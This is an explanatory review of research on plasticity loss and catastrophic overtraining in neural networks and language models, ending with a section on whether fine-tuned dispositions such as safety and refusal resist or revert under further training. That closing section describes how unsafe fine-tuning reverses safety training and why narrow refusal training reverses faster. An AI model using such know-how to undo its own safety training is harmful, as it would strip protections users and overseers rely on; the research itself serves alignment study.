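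Even this range depends on a power law being the right shape of formula. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a straight line, which matches the eight onsets almost as well and puts the onset for seven billion weights at 12.6 trillion tokens. A formula based on the logarithm of size puts it at only 0.9 trillion. Of the four shapes they tried, the power law best predicted each onset from the other seven, with a typical error of 18 tasks, compared with 25 for the logarithm and 31 for the straight line. This is a reason to prefer the power law within the range of sizes they tested, but only a weak reason to rely on it at 22 times the size.

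If the formula holds, some existing models are past the point where decline begins and others are far from it. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, and the predicted onset for a model of that size is about 10 trillion. The larger Olmo 3 model was pre-trained on at most 5.9 trillion tokens, far below its predicted onset of about 32 trillion. Developers should therefore look for the effect first in small models with very long pre-training.

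### Longer pre-training, worse fine-tuned models

Springer and colleagues had already studied larger models in 2025 with a different measure. They took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each on the same examples of good answers to instructions. They tried several learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the rate that gave the best instruction-following.

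Springer and colleagues tested a model at different points in pre-training, both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model improved throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training did worse than the one with 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed like a model with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Beyond some amount, more pre-training makes the model worse after later modification, even though it makes the unmodified model better.

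*EvoLM* (2025), a study of how the stages of training affect one another, helps explain why developers had not expected this. It notes that most earlier evidence for reliable improvement in heavily pre-trained models came from tests run before post-training.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in two models with 7 billion weights, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues give the training budget for this test as 2 trillion tokens, but Springer and colleagues give it as up to 3 trillion. The checkpoints they list go up to 3.9 trillion tokens for OLMo-2-7B and only 1.3 trillion for LLM360-Amber.

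All these budgets are well below the 9 trillion tokens at which the multilingual formula predicts a decline. The fine-tuned OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the formula predicts a decline at 1.8 trillion. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test because the formula has wide error margins and one study measured how fast a model learns Vietnamese, while the other measured the quality of a model's answers after fine-tuning.

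### Controlled runs and the noise experiment

Another problem with the OLMo-1B checkpoints is that they all come from a single training run, in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints therefore had both more pre-training and a lower learning rate when saved, and either difference could have made them harder to fine-tune.

To separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own complete run, and the learning rate always fell to zero by the end, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens had trained for longer than one trained on 32 billion but had the same final learning rate.

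They first tested how well these models tolerated random damage. They added noise to every weight:

θ(noisy) = θ + ε

Here ε is a random change with an average of zero. Its typical size in each layer was proportional to the size of that layer's weights before any training, so every model received noise of the same strength. The team then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

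The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training, an effect called progressive sensitivity. At first, the noisy model still improved with more pre-training, because the gains from pre-training were larger than the extra damage from noise. Beyond a certain point, the extra damage was larger, and the noisy model got worse. This point came earlier with stronger noise.

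Fine-tuning, which changes the weights less randomly, had a similar effect. At a fixed learning rate, it raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in models that had been pre-trained for longer. Every model's learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of pre-training, so different final rates cannot explain this.

Springer and colleagues also worked out why it could happen in a much simpler network, with two matrices of weights and no non-linear function between them. Such a network learns the features of a task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But noise in the weights can now distort that feature too, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. In the idealised case, the loss after noise therefore changes by

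2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose the width is 100 and γ is 0.05, so that 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4, while noise in the weights raises it by 1, so the loss still falls overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09, while noise raises it by 0.15. Learning such weak features therefore improves the network if its weights are undisturbed, but makes it worse once noise disturbs them.

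The learning rate may still play a part. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to lowering the rate during pre-training, which increases the model's sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upwards around its weights). The controlled runs do not rule this out, because although they all ended at a learning rate of zero, the longer ones spent more steps at low rates.

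However, sharpness accounts for only part of the damage. For a small random change to the weights, the expected rise in loss is approximately proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Springer and colleagues found that this approximation holds for very small changes but underestimates the damage from larger ones, including those made by fine-tuning.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related instability in other language models. It tests whether a model's final weights still end up in the same region of low loss after small changes to the model during fine-tuning. Longer pre-training made this more likely in small vision models, but not consistently in language models, where it sometimes made the outcome less stable. The paper tentatively links this instability to the brittleness that Springer and colleagues describe.

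### Loss of plasticity or fragility

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. But much of the evidence on overtraining is about fragility, meaning how much performance a model loses when its weights change. A fragile model can still learn new things well.

Fine-tuning could still change the weights of the long-trained models. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, the distance the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pre-training. The Atari agent's weights, by contrast, changed less each time it returned to the game Alien, even though its loss was still large.

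The clearest case of fragility without loss of plasticity comes from fine-tuning OLMo-1B to answer questions about images. The longer the model was pre-trained, the better it learned this new task, as measured by its scores on image questions. But after longer pre-training, fine-tuning also lowered its scores on several text benchmarks by more, and on one of them the extra pre-training left the fine-tuned model with a lower score.

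Other results do point to poorer learning. OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning. In the controlled runs, models with very long pre-training also did worse on two of the new tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying questions. They did worse even with the best learning rate for each model. Measured by performance after fine-tuning, these models had lost plasticity.

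But fragility could also have caused the measured loss of plasticity. A model needs its general knowledge of language to follow instructions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. If fine-tuning makes the model forget some of that knowledge, the model will do worse on the new task even if it can still learn new skills as well as ever.

Fragility can also make a model less adaptable in practice, because updates small enough to protect its old abilities may be too small for it to learn a new task. Springer and colleagues describe three possibilities as pre-training gets longer. If the best learning rate for the new task stays the same, both old and new abilities eventually suffer. If it falls slowly, performance on the new task may improve while old abilities decline. If it falls quickly, both can improve.

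*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (July 2026) suggests that the damage also depends on how fine-tuning begins. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with two gentler methods on the same OLMo-1B checkpoints. One shifted gradually from the pre-training loss to the fine-tuning loss, and the other mixed a fixed share of pre-training text into the new data throughout. Both kept strong performance on the new task and reduced the harm from overtraining. All three methods started from the same checkpoints, so at least part of the harm came from the abrupt switch. A simple inability to learn would not easily explain this result, which resembles the benefit of gradual change in the image tasks.

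The Vietnamese experiment is better evidence for loss of plasticity in the strict sense, because it doesn't count what the copy forgets. It also held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each task, so a falling rate during pre-training cannot explain the decline. Fragility could still contribute, because knowledge from the other languages helps the model with Vietnamese, and early steps on Vietnamese could damage some of that knowledge. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose one learning rate for each model size, based on how well new models learned English, so the experiment doesn't show whether later checkpoints would have learned better with a lower rate.

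An experiment could separate the two explanations by training copies of early and late checkpoints on arbitrary targets, such as the random ones Lyle and colleagues used, with the best learning rate for each copy. Damage to earlier knowledge would matter much less on such a task. If the late checkpoint still learned more slowly, fragility would be an unlikely explanation.

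## Why networks stop learning well

Researchers have proposed several causes of plasticity loss but have not agreed on one. The most common explanations are that some of a network's units stop activating, its weights grow too large, its features become too similar, or its loss surface becomes flat in most directions. These changes often occur together, so it is hard to tell a cause from a side effect.

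### Silent units

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. With a common function called ReLU, the output is the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise:

h = max(0, z), where z = w·x + b

Here x stands for the inputs, w for their weights and b for an adjustable constant. The gradient for w is the product of the error signal from later layers, the slope of the function at z, and the input x. When z is negative, the slope is zero, so the gradient is zero too.

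Suppose w·x never exceeds 10, and one very large step moves b from −1 to −20. Now z is negative for every input, so no example produces a gradient for w or b, and further training doesn't change them. The weights that carry the unit's output to the next layer also stop changing, because their gradient is proportional to h, which is now zero. The unit recovers only if its inputs change enough to make z positive again.

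Researchers look for such units with a dormancy score, which compares a unit's average activity with that of its layer:

s_i = mean |h_i| / (average of mean |h_k| over all units k in the layer)

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues count a unit as dormant if its score, which is its mean activity divided by the layer's average, is 0.01 or less. If the four units of a layer have mean activities of 0.002, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the layer's average is about 0.4, so the first unit scores 0.005 and counts as dormant.

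A dormant unit is not necessarily dead. Their language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that usually lets a little gradient through even when z is negative. A unit that responds strongly to one rare word can also count as dormant, because its average activation is very low. The score is relative, so it does not detect a layer whose units all weaken together.

### Growing weights

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the previous layer's outputs to a standard average and spread. If all the previous layer's weights double, its outputs double and the normalisation cancels the change. The previous layer is therefore scale-invariant, meaning that the network's answers depend on the direction of that layer's weight vector w, not its length.

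The length still affects learning. Turning a vector twice as long by the same angle takes a change twice as large, so the loss rises or falls half as steeply:

∇L(2w) = ½ ∇L(w)

If a weight vector has length 10, its gradient has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step has length 0.1, which is 1% of the weight vector's length. If the weights double, the gradient shrinks to 0.5 and the step to 0.05, which is 0.25% of the new length of 20. The same learning rate therefore has a quarter of its former relative effect. In general, this effect is proportional to γ / ‖w‖², where γ is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Researchers call this quantity the effective learning rate.

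Plain gradient steps also make the weights of such a layer grow. Changing only the length of w does not change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to w. By Pythagoras,

‖w(new)‖² = ‖w‖² + γ² ‖∇L‖²

Every step therefore lengthens the vector a little, and the effective learning rate falls even if the developer keeps γ constant.

The effect is weaker in language models. AdamW's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so doubling the weights only about halves each step's relative effect. Weight decay also limits how much the weights grow. In the multilingual models, normalisation comes before each block of layers, so doubling one layer's weights does change the output. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide for those models.

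### Features that become alike

The last hidden layer of a network turns each input into a list of features, and the output layer computes weighted sums of them. A hundred units that always rise and fall together provide only one independent feature. Researchers often measure this with the effective rank. They compute how strongly the features vary in each independent direction (the singular values), convert these strengths into shares p_i that add up to 1, and take

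effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, although the network still has four features.

Training on one task can lower the rank because the task does not need more features. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can map all cats to nearly the same features. If the next task is to tell long-haired cats from short-haired ones, the features reaching the output layer are almost identical for both, and training has to rebuild the difference in earlier layers. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that the same compression that helps a network generalise on a fixed task harms its later learning. They trained four kinds of network on 40 image tasks in a row. As accuracy on the training images fell, the share of dead or duplicate units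 rose. Normalisation layers generally kept the rank higher.

### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki and colleagues offer an explanation for why training on a new task fails to restore the missing features, which low rank alone does not explain. They describe regions of weight space in which the gradient at every point lies along the region. Gradient steps can move the weights around within a flat region of this kind but never out of it, although a finite step can leave a curved one.

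Dead units create one such region, because their incoming weights stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. Duplicate units create another. If two units have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, they produce the same output and receive the same error signal, so their gradients are identical and the units stay identical after each step. A layer of 100 units in 50 such pairs can compute only what a layer of 50 units can. The gradients match on any data, so training on a new task does not separate the pairs.

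Joudaki and colleagues tested this by widening a trained network with copies of its own units and continuing to train it. The wide network stayed within the limits of the narrow one with either plain gradient steps or Adam, the method that AdamW refines. Random noise allowed it to escape those limits. In simple networks, one step with noise of about 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start the copies drifting apart. Vision transformers (image networks similar in design to language models) also escaped the limits but did not move far beyond them.

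Real networks are rarely exactly in such a region. In a network with GELU, few units have a slope of exactly zero, and units that are similar but not identical receive slightly different gradients. Joudaki and colleagues found that the regions are often unstable, so a small disturbance tends to grow. They add that weight decay could break some of the symmetries between duplicate units. The proofs explain why gradient steps alone may not repair a damaged network, but they don't establish that a language model ever gets stuck in ordinary training.

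### The neural tangent kernel and flat directions

A gradient step on one example also changes the network's outputs on other examples. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix that says by how much. For a network with a single output f(x), its entry for two inputs is the product of their gradients with respect to the weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

In the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the dot product of the gradients, K, is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. A gradient step on the first input changes only w₁, so if it raises the output on that input by 0.1, it also raises the output on the second by 0.1. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), K is zero, and training on one doesn't change the output on the other.

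The kernel also determines how fast each part of the error disappears. Errors on a set of examples form a pattern, such as too high on some and too low on others, and any pattern is a sum of basic patterns called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if gradient steps correct that pattern quickly. In a network whose kernel stays constant, with squared error as the loss, the share of a pattern that remains after k steps is

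(1 − γλ)^k

With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 training steps almost eliminate an error pattern with eigenvalue λ = 1 but leave 90% of one with λ = 0.01. To shrink by 90% in that time, a pattern needs an eigenvalue of at least 0.23. If most eigenvalues are below such a threshold, the network can learn a new task in the available steps only if its errors lie in the few patterns with larger eigenvalues.

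Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that this happens in networks that lose plasticity. At the start of each new task, they measured curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. Its main part has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel, once the kernel is weighted for the loss function. In a network trained on pairs of ImageNet classes, many directions still had useful curvature at task 50, but nearly all were close to flat by task 300. In their experiments, this collapse came before the failures to learn.

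Their theory also connects the other mechanisms. The number of curved directions in a layer is roughly the number of independent input features times the number of independent error signals. A layer with 100 such features and 10 such signals has about 1,000 curved directions. If silent or duplicate units reduce the features to 50, only about 500 remain.

Prakash and colleagues then added terms to the loss to prevent the collapse, and tested them on four problems: handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, the ImageNet pairs, a growing set of image classes, and a simulated walking robot. Rewarding a high feature rank was not enough on any of them. Penalising large weights worked on most problems but failed on the ImageNet pairs. Using both terms preserved plasticity on all four, and the curvature stayed spread over many directions.

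This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the training and observed the effect. But the added terms also changed the weights and features, so the experiment does not isolate curvature as the cause. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical and have no results for language models.

Springer and colleagues found that long pre-training makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. This could happen alongside spectral collapse if a few directions become very steep while most become flat. Steep directions limit the learning rate γ, since an error grows when γλ exceeds 2. If one eigenvalue λ is 100, γ must stay below 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, 99% of an error pattern with λ = 0.01 would remain after 100 steps. It is only a possibility that one network has both problems, as the two teams studied different networks and measured sensitivity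 on different data.

### How well the warning signs predict learning

If these mechanisms explain plasticity loss, measuring them should show which checkpoints will learn well. Wang and colleagues tested this on two problems. In one, small networks learned to predict a number from slowly changing inputs. In the other, networks classified handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently in each task. They saved 201 checkpoints per run on the regression problem and 161 on the digits. For each pair of checkpoints, they checked whether a measure correctly predicted which one would reduce its loss by a larger share in one gradient step on a new task, which guessing would get right half the time.

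| Measure | Regression | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 99% | 91% |
| Rank of the neural tangent kernel | 77% | not computed |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73% | 82% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70% | 86% |
| Share of active units | 67% | 35% |

On the digits, checkpoints with more active units usually learned less, so the share of active units was a worse predictor of learning than guessing. Feature rank predicted learning fairly well on the digits but only modestly well on the regression problem.

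Optimization readiness, the team's own measure, multiplies the squared length of the gradient, relative to the loss, by how well gradients from different small batches agree. The team proved that, under suitable conditions, it sets a minimum for the gain from a single step, so its success at predicting a single step is unsurprising. It also remained the best measure over 100 steps.

Its advantage is that it uses the correct answers for the new task. Feature rank, kernel rank and unit activity depend only on the network and its inputs, so they cannot be used to tell whether the new task's errors lie in patterns the network learns quickly or slowly. The drawback is that a developer must know the next task in advance. Wang and colleagues also used very small networks, with at most three hidden layers of 100 units.

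### Measurements inside language models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for several of these signs in the models from their multilingual experiment. After every cycle, they measured unit activity on 256 Vietnamese passages. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-weight model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106-million-weight model.

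The dormant units were concentrated in one layer. The model with 53 million weights has nine layers with 2,816 units each, so 95% of one layer is only about a tenth of the total. The model with 12 million weights did not fit the dormant-unit explanation. It lost the most plasticity of the three, and it kept getting worse after the fifth cycle even though its share of dormant units did not rise after that point.

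The average size of the weights matched the decline no better. In the 53-million model, the weights grew steadily on average from the first cycle to the seventh, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. The 106-million model began to decline in the eighth cycle, and its weights shrank on average from then until the twentieth.

The team also examined attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. They called a head lazy if it spread its attention almost evenly over the text, and collapsed if it concentrated on very few tokens. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million model, but only after it in the 12-million model. Collapsed heads increased in the 53-million model and decreased in the 106-million one. The ninth layer of the 53-million model collapsed for several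 cycles and then recovered, so this kind of damage is not always permanent.

In the 12-million model, plasticity kept falling without a rise in dormant units, and in the 106-million model it fell while the average weight shrank. So neither more dormant units nor larger weights can explain every loss of plasticity. A developer could not have used a single threshold for either measure to tell when the decline began.

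Silent units and large weights could still be harmful despite these mismatches. The early benefit of learning other languages could hide damage from growing weights. The average also covers the whole network, but the effective learning rate depends on the weights of each layer, which may grow in one layer and shrink in another. Different models may also lose plasticity for different reasons. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not report feature rank or curvature, so their results neither support nor contradict the spectral collapse account.

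Even a close match between dormant units and poorer learning would not have shown that one causes the other, because something else could increase both over a long training run. To find out whether a mechanism matters, researchers have to change it and see whether plasticity changes too.

### Weight decay as an intervention

Weight decay is a convenient way to do this because developers already use it and can set its strength. In AdamW, its formula is

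θ(new) = θ′ − γδθ(old)

Here θ′ is the weights after the gradient part of the step, and δ is the weight decay setting, usually 0.1 in language models. With a learning rate of 0.0004, a setting of 0.1 removes 0.004% of a weight per step. A weight that received no gradient would shrink to 37% of its original size in 25,000 steps, or in about 8,300 steps at a setting of 0.3.

Han and colleagues compared language models that they had pre-trained with different settings and then fine-tuned in the same way. The models had up to 4 billion weights and came from two families, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. Most were trained on 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio that an influential study had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. One group was trained on 140. Six of the twelve fine-tuning tasks required step-by-step reasoning, five covered language and common sense, and one covered refusing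 harmful requests. The last column below shows the setting with the best average performance on the reasoning tasks.

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best setting by pre-training loss | Best setting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

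For the OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per weight, pre-training loss was lowest with weight decay at the usual 0.1 (2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0). After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, however, the models trained at 0.3 and 1.0 both did better than the one trained at 0.1. A developer who chose by pre-training loss would have picked the model that learned these tasks least well.

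The 0.3 model's advantage appeared only with further training, so this result is evidence about plasticity. Before fine-tuning, the 0.3 model also scored lower on five standard tests of language and common sense (60% against 61%). Han and colleagues regard the effect of weight decay on fine-tuned performance as causal because they varied only this setting.

The comparison at 140 tokens per weight is weaker than that suggests, because it uses only four models and the team took the one with a setting of 0.1 from an earlier paper instead of training it themselves. But the result agrees with those from larger groups of models at 20 tokens per weight, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

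Smaller weights could explain the result by raising the effective learning rate, since the same fine-tuning step would change a model with smaller weights more. If so, a higher learning rate in fine-tuning should help the models with larger weights catch up. Han and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per weight at three learning rates, the highest six times the lowest, and also varied the fine-tuning batch size and weight decay. Stronger weight decay in pre-training still gave better results with the best combination of settings for each model. Step size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the models needed learning rates outside this range.

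A head start from pre-training is harder to rule out. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles from the models' internal features. The classifiers were generally more accurate for models trained with stronger weight decay. Such a model may have less to learn in fine-tuning because useful information is already easy to extract, even if its pre-training loss is higher. It would then be a better starting point for these tasks without being better at learning something unrelated to its earlier training.

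The models with stronger weight decay also had a smaller gap between their fit to training text and their fit to new text, so they may have held more general patterns and fewer details of particular documents. At a weight decay of 1.0, a matrix that controls where attention goes had about half its usual rank. This suggests that not every loss of rank is harmful, though the rank of a weight matrix is a different quantity from the rank of the features. Han and colleagues describe all these internal changes as correlations, because weight decay alters them together.

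The study compares finished models and does not follow plasticity during training. It shows that weight decay can make a model easier to adapt, but it does not show that growing weights cause the decline in the multilingual experiment, where every model used a weight decay of 0.1. It also does not give a setting for the largest training runs. The weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 at 20 tokens per weight to 0.3 at 140, and Han and colleagues think it may fall further with longer training. For comparison, Llama-3-8B received nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

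## Whether trained dispositions resist, revert or leave traces

A disposition is a lasting tendency in how a model answers, such as honesty, refusal of harmful requests or a friendly tone. Fine-tuning can change a disposition without teaching the model any new skill, as when OpenAI trained its models to mention goblins less often.

Researchers make three claims about changes to a model's dispositions. A model resists if giving it a new disposition takes more training than removing it. It reverts if further training moves it back towards its earlier behaviour, even when the new data do not favour that behaviour. Earlier training leaves a trace if two models give the same answers now but respond differently to the next round of training. Each claim needs its own test. For example, a model that loses its politeness after training on rude answers may simply have learned to be rude from them,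 so the loss is not evidence of reversion.

### The elasticity account

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to keep their pre-trained behaviour, and return to it, because pre-training uses vastly more text than alignment, the later training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. They call this tendency elasticity.

The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a token probability p, storing that token takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the model's loss on the token in different units. Lowering the loss therefore means compressing the training text better. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, so when it must compress several datasets, it saves the most space by fitting the largest one well.

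Their theorem considers a very large dataset D₁ (pre-training), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a much smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the model fits both of the others less well, but its fit to D₂ worsens faster by a factor of roughly

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars stand for the size of a dataset. If D₁ is a thousand times as large as D₂, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

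The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the fine-tuning loss usually has no term for the pre-training text. The size of D₁ can therefore affect fine-tuning only through the weights that pre-training produced. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of answers within each dataset, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. So the case for elasticity depends heavily on experiments.

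### Training in both directions

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained the checkpoints on one another's answers to new prompts. Training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers continues in the direction of the fine-tuning, so they call it forward alignment. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers goes back towards the pre-trained model, so they call it inverse alignment.

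Training loss was lower in the inverse direction than in the forward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The difference ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. For Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on the general instruction dataset Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 in the inverse direction and 0.202 in the forward direction.

The direction of the difference is very consistent, but the two directions use different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others. The loss on a set of answers has two parts:

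loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here q is the distribution that produced the answers, and p is the distribution of the model in training. H(q) is the entropy of the answers, which is the loss that remains even for a perfect imitator. KL(q‖p) is the extra loss from the mismatch between the two distributions. If the entropy was 0.14 for the earlier checkpoint's answers and 0.19 for the later one's, the extra loss would be 0.019 in the inverse direction and 0.012 in the forward direction, so going back would have been slightly harder.

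The lower losses show that the later checkpoints could predict the earlier ones' answers more easily than the reverse, but not that their behaviour was easier to change or that pre-training was the reason. The later checkpoints had more fine-tuning on similar text, which could help them fit any answers in that style. A better test would count the training steps each checkpoint needs before its behaviour matches the other's.

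### Resistance and the training method

How hard it is to remove a disposition also depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most US Democrats and most US Republicans answer differently. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers and then trained each copy again.

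A second round of ordinary fine-tuning could remove the political leaning from all eleven copies, each of which became balanced at some mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, left the copies close to their original leanings when the data was balanced. With DPO, the most one-sided copies needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced.

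The loss functions explain much of this difference. Fine-tuning on example answers has the lowest loss when the model gives each answer as often as the data do, wherever the model started. In its usual form, DPO instead scores a model by how far its preferences have moved from those it had at the start of the stage. For a question with two possible answers, A and B, the loss is lowest when

odds after = odds before × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

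The odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, q is the share of pairs in which A is preferred, and β is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If A is preferred in half the pairs, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. With β at 0.1 and odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A, B has to be preferred in about 61% of the pairs before the two answers become equally likely. The resistance in this case comes from the training objective, which uses the starting model as its reference, so explaining it doesn't require a pull towards pre-training.

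Liu and colleagues also used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. When the training sequence included GRPO, some copies stayed one-sided whatever mixture they were trained on last. Under GRPO, a model learns only from differences in reward between its answers, so a model that has come to choose the same option in nearly every sample has little to learn from.

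### Reversal under opposite training

Ji and colleagues tested for reversion by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one kind and then on 100 to 2,000 of the opposite kind. They did this with positive and then negative film reviews, and separately with safe and then unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster after a few opposite examples, and then the decline slowed.

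The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with longer pre-training. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model far from its pre-trained behaviour returns to it quickly, then resists further change once it gets close.

The opposite examples could cause the drop without any pull from pre-training, because they directly teach the model the opposite behaviour. The effect of longer pre-training also fits progressive sensitivity, the finding that the same weight change does more damage to a model that was pre-trained for longer. Separating these explanations requires knowing how much of a reversal comes from the new data and how much from the state of the model.

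### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how a single step of fine-tuning changes a disposition. They first choose a set of answers that count as aligned, such as safe answers, positive reviews or answers without goblins. The alignment score S is the probability that the model's answer belongs to this set, averaged over prompts.

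The calculation is easiest to follow for one prompt with one-token answers. Let π be the model's current distribution over answers, π⁺ the total probability of the aligned ones and π⁻ the total probability of the rest. Let a be the distribution over answers when the answer is aligned, and b the distribution when it is not, so that π = π⁺a + π⁻b. If p is the distribution of answers in the training data and γ is the learning rate, one small step changes the score by about

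ΔS = γ · π⁺π⁻ · (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = (a − b) · Kp

rebound force = −(a − b) · Kπ

K is the neural tangent kernel, the matrix that says how a step on one output changes the others.

The driving force raises the score if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones, after the kernel accounts for how training on one answer affects another. The rebound force depends only on the model and is the term by which the model's current output distribution opposes further change.

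The factor π⁺π⁻ scales both forces. It is 0.25 when the model gives aligned answers half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. A disposition that the model shows almost always or almost never therefore changes slowly at first, whatever the training data.

For longer answers, Huang and colleagues add up such terms over all the tokens. They assume the kernel's relative structure stays about the same during fine-tuning, so their result covers small amounts of further training and not pre-training.

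### A worked example

In the simplest case, K is the identity matrix, which means that a step that raises the model's score for one answer does not directly alter its scores for the others. The rebound force is then

−π⁺ Σ aᵢ² + π⁻ Σ bᵢ²

The sum of the squared probabilities measures how concentrated a distribution is. It is 1 for a single answer, 0.5 for two equally likely answers, and 0.1 for ten.

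Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over ten non-aligned answers. If its aligned answers are also equally likely, the rebound force for two of them is

−0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44

and for ten of them it is

−0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08

Now someone fine-tunes both models only on the ten non-aligned answers, in equal shares. The driving force is −0.1 for each model, but the total is −0.54 for the model with two aligned answers and −0.18 for the model with ten, so the same data reverse the narrower disposition three times as fast. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the score by about 0.5 percentage points in the narrow model and 0.16 in the varied one.

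The rebound force sounds like something that makes a disposition fade by itself, but adding the two forces shows that it does not:

driving force + rebound force = (a − b) · K(p − π)

If the training data match the model's own distribution, p equals π and the sum is zero. For the model with two aligned answers, the driving force would be +0.44, which cancels the rebound force of −0.44. Individual batches can still shift the model a little by chance, but a disposition wears away steadily only when the new data differ from what the model already does.

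The formula also has no separate term for the pre-trained model. Pre-training affects the rebound force only through the model's current answers and kernel, so the force need not point back to the pre-trained state, unlike the pull towards pre-training in the elasticity account.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse. The rebound force does grow towards either extreme, but the gate that multiplies it shrinks. In the example with two aligned answers, the rebound force is −0.32 at an alignment score of 70% and −0.49 at 99%, but its effect after gating falls from −0.067 to −0.005. A nearly certain disposition should therefore change slowly at first, then faster once it has weakened.

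### Tests of reversion

The forces are too complex to measure directly in a large language model, so Huang and colleagues tested whether models behave as the formula predicts. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to study how narrow answers affect reversal. They trained the models to respond safely to dangerous requests with four kinds of answers:

- the same refusal sentence every time
- one of ten refusal sentences
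- varied safe answers from another model
- the same varied answers, rewritten in ten styles

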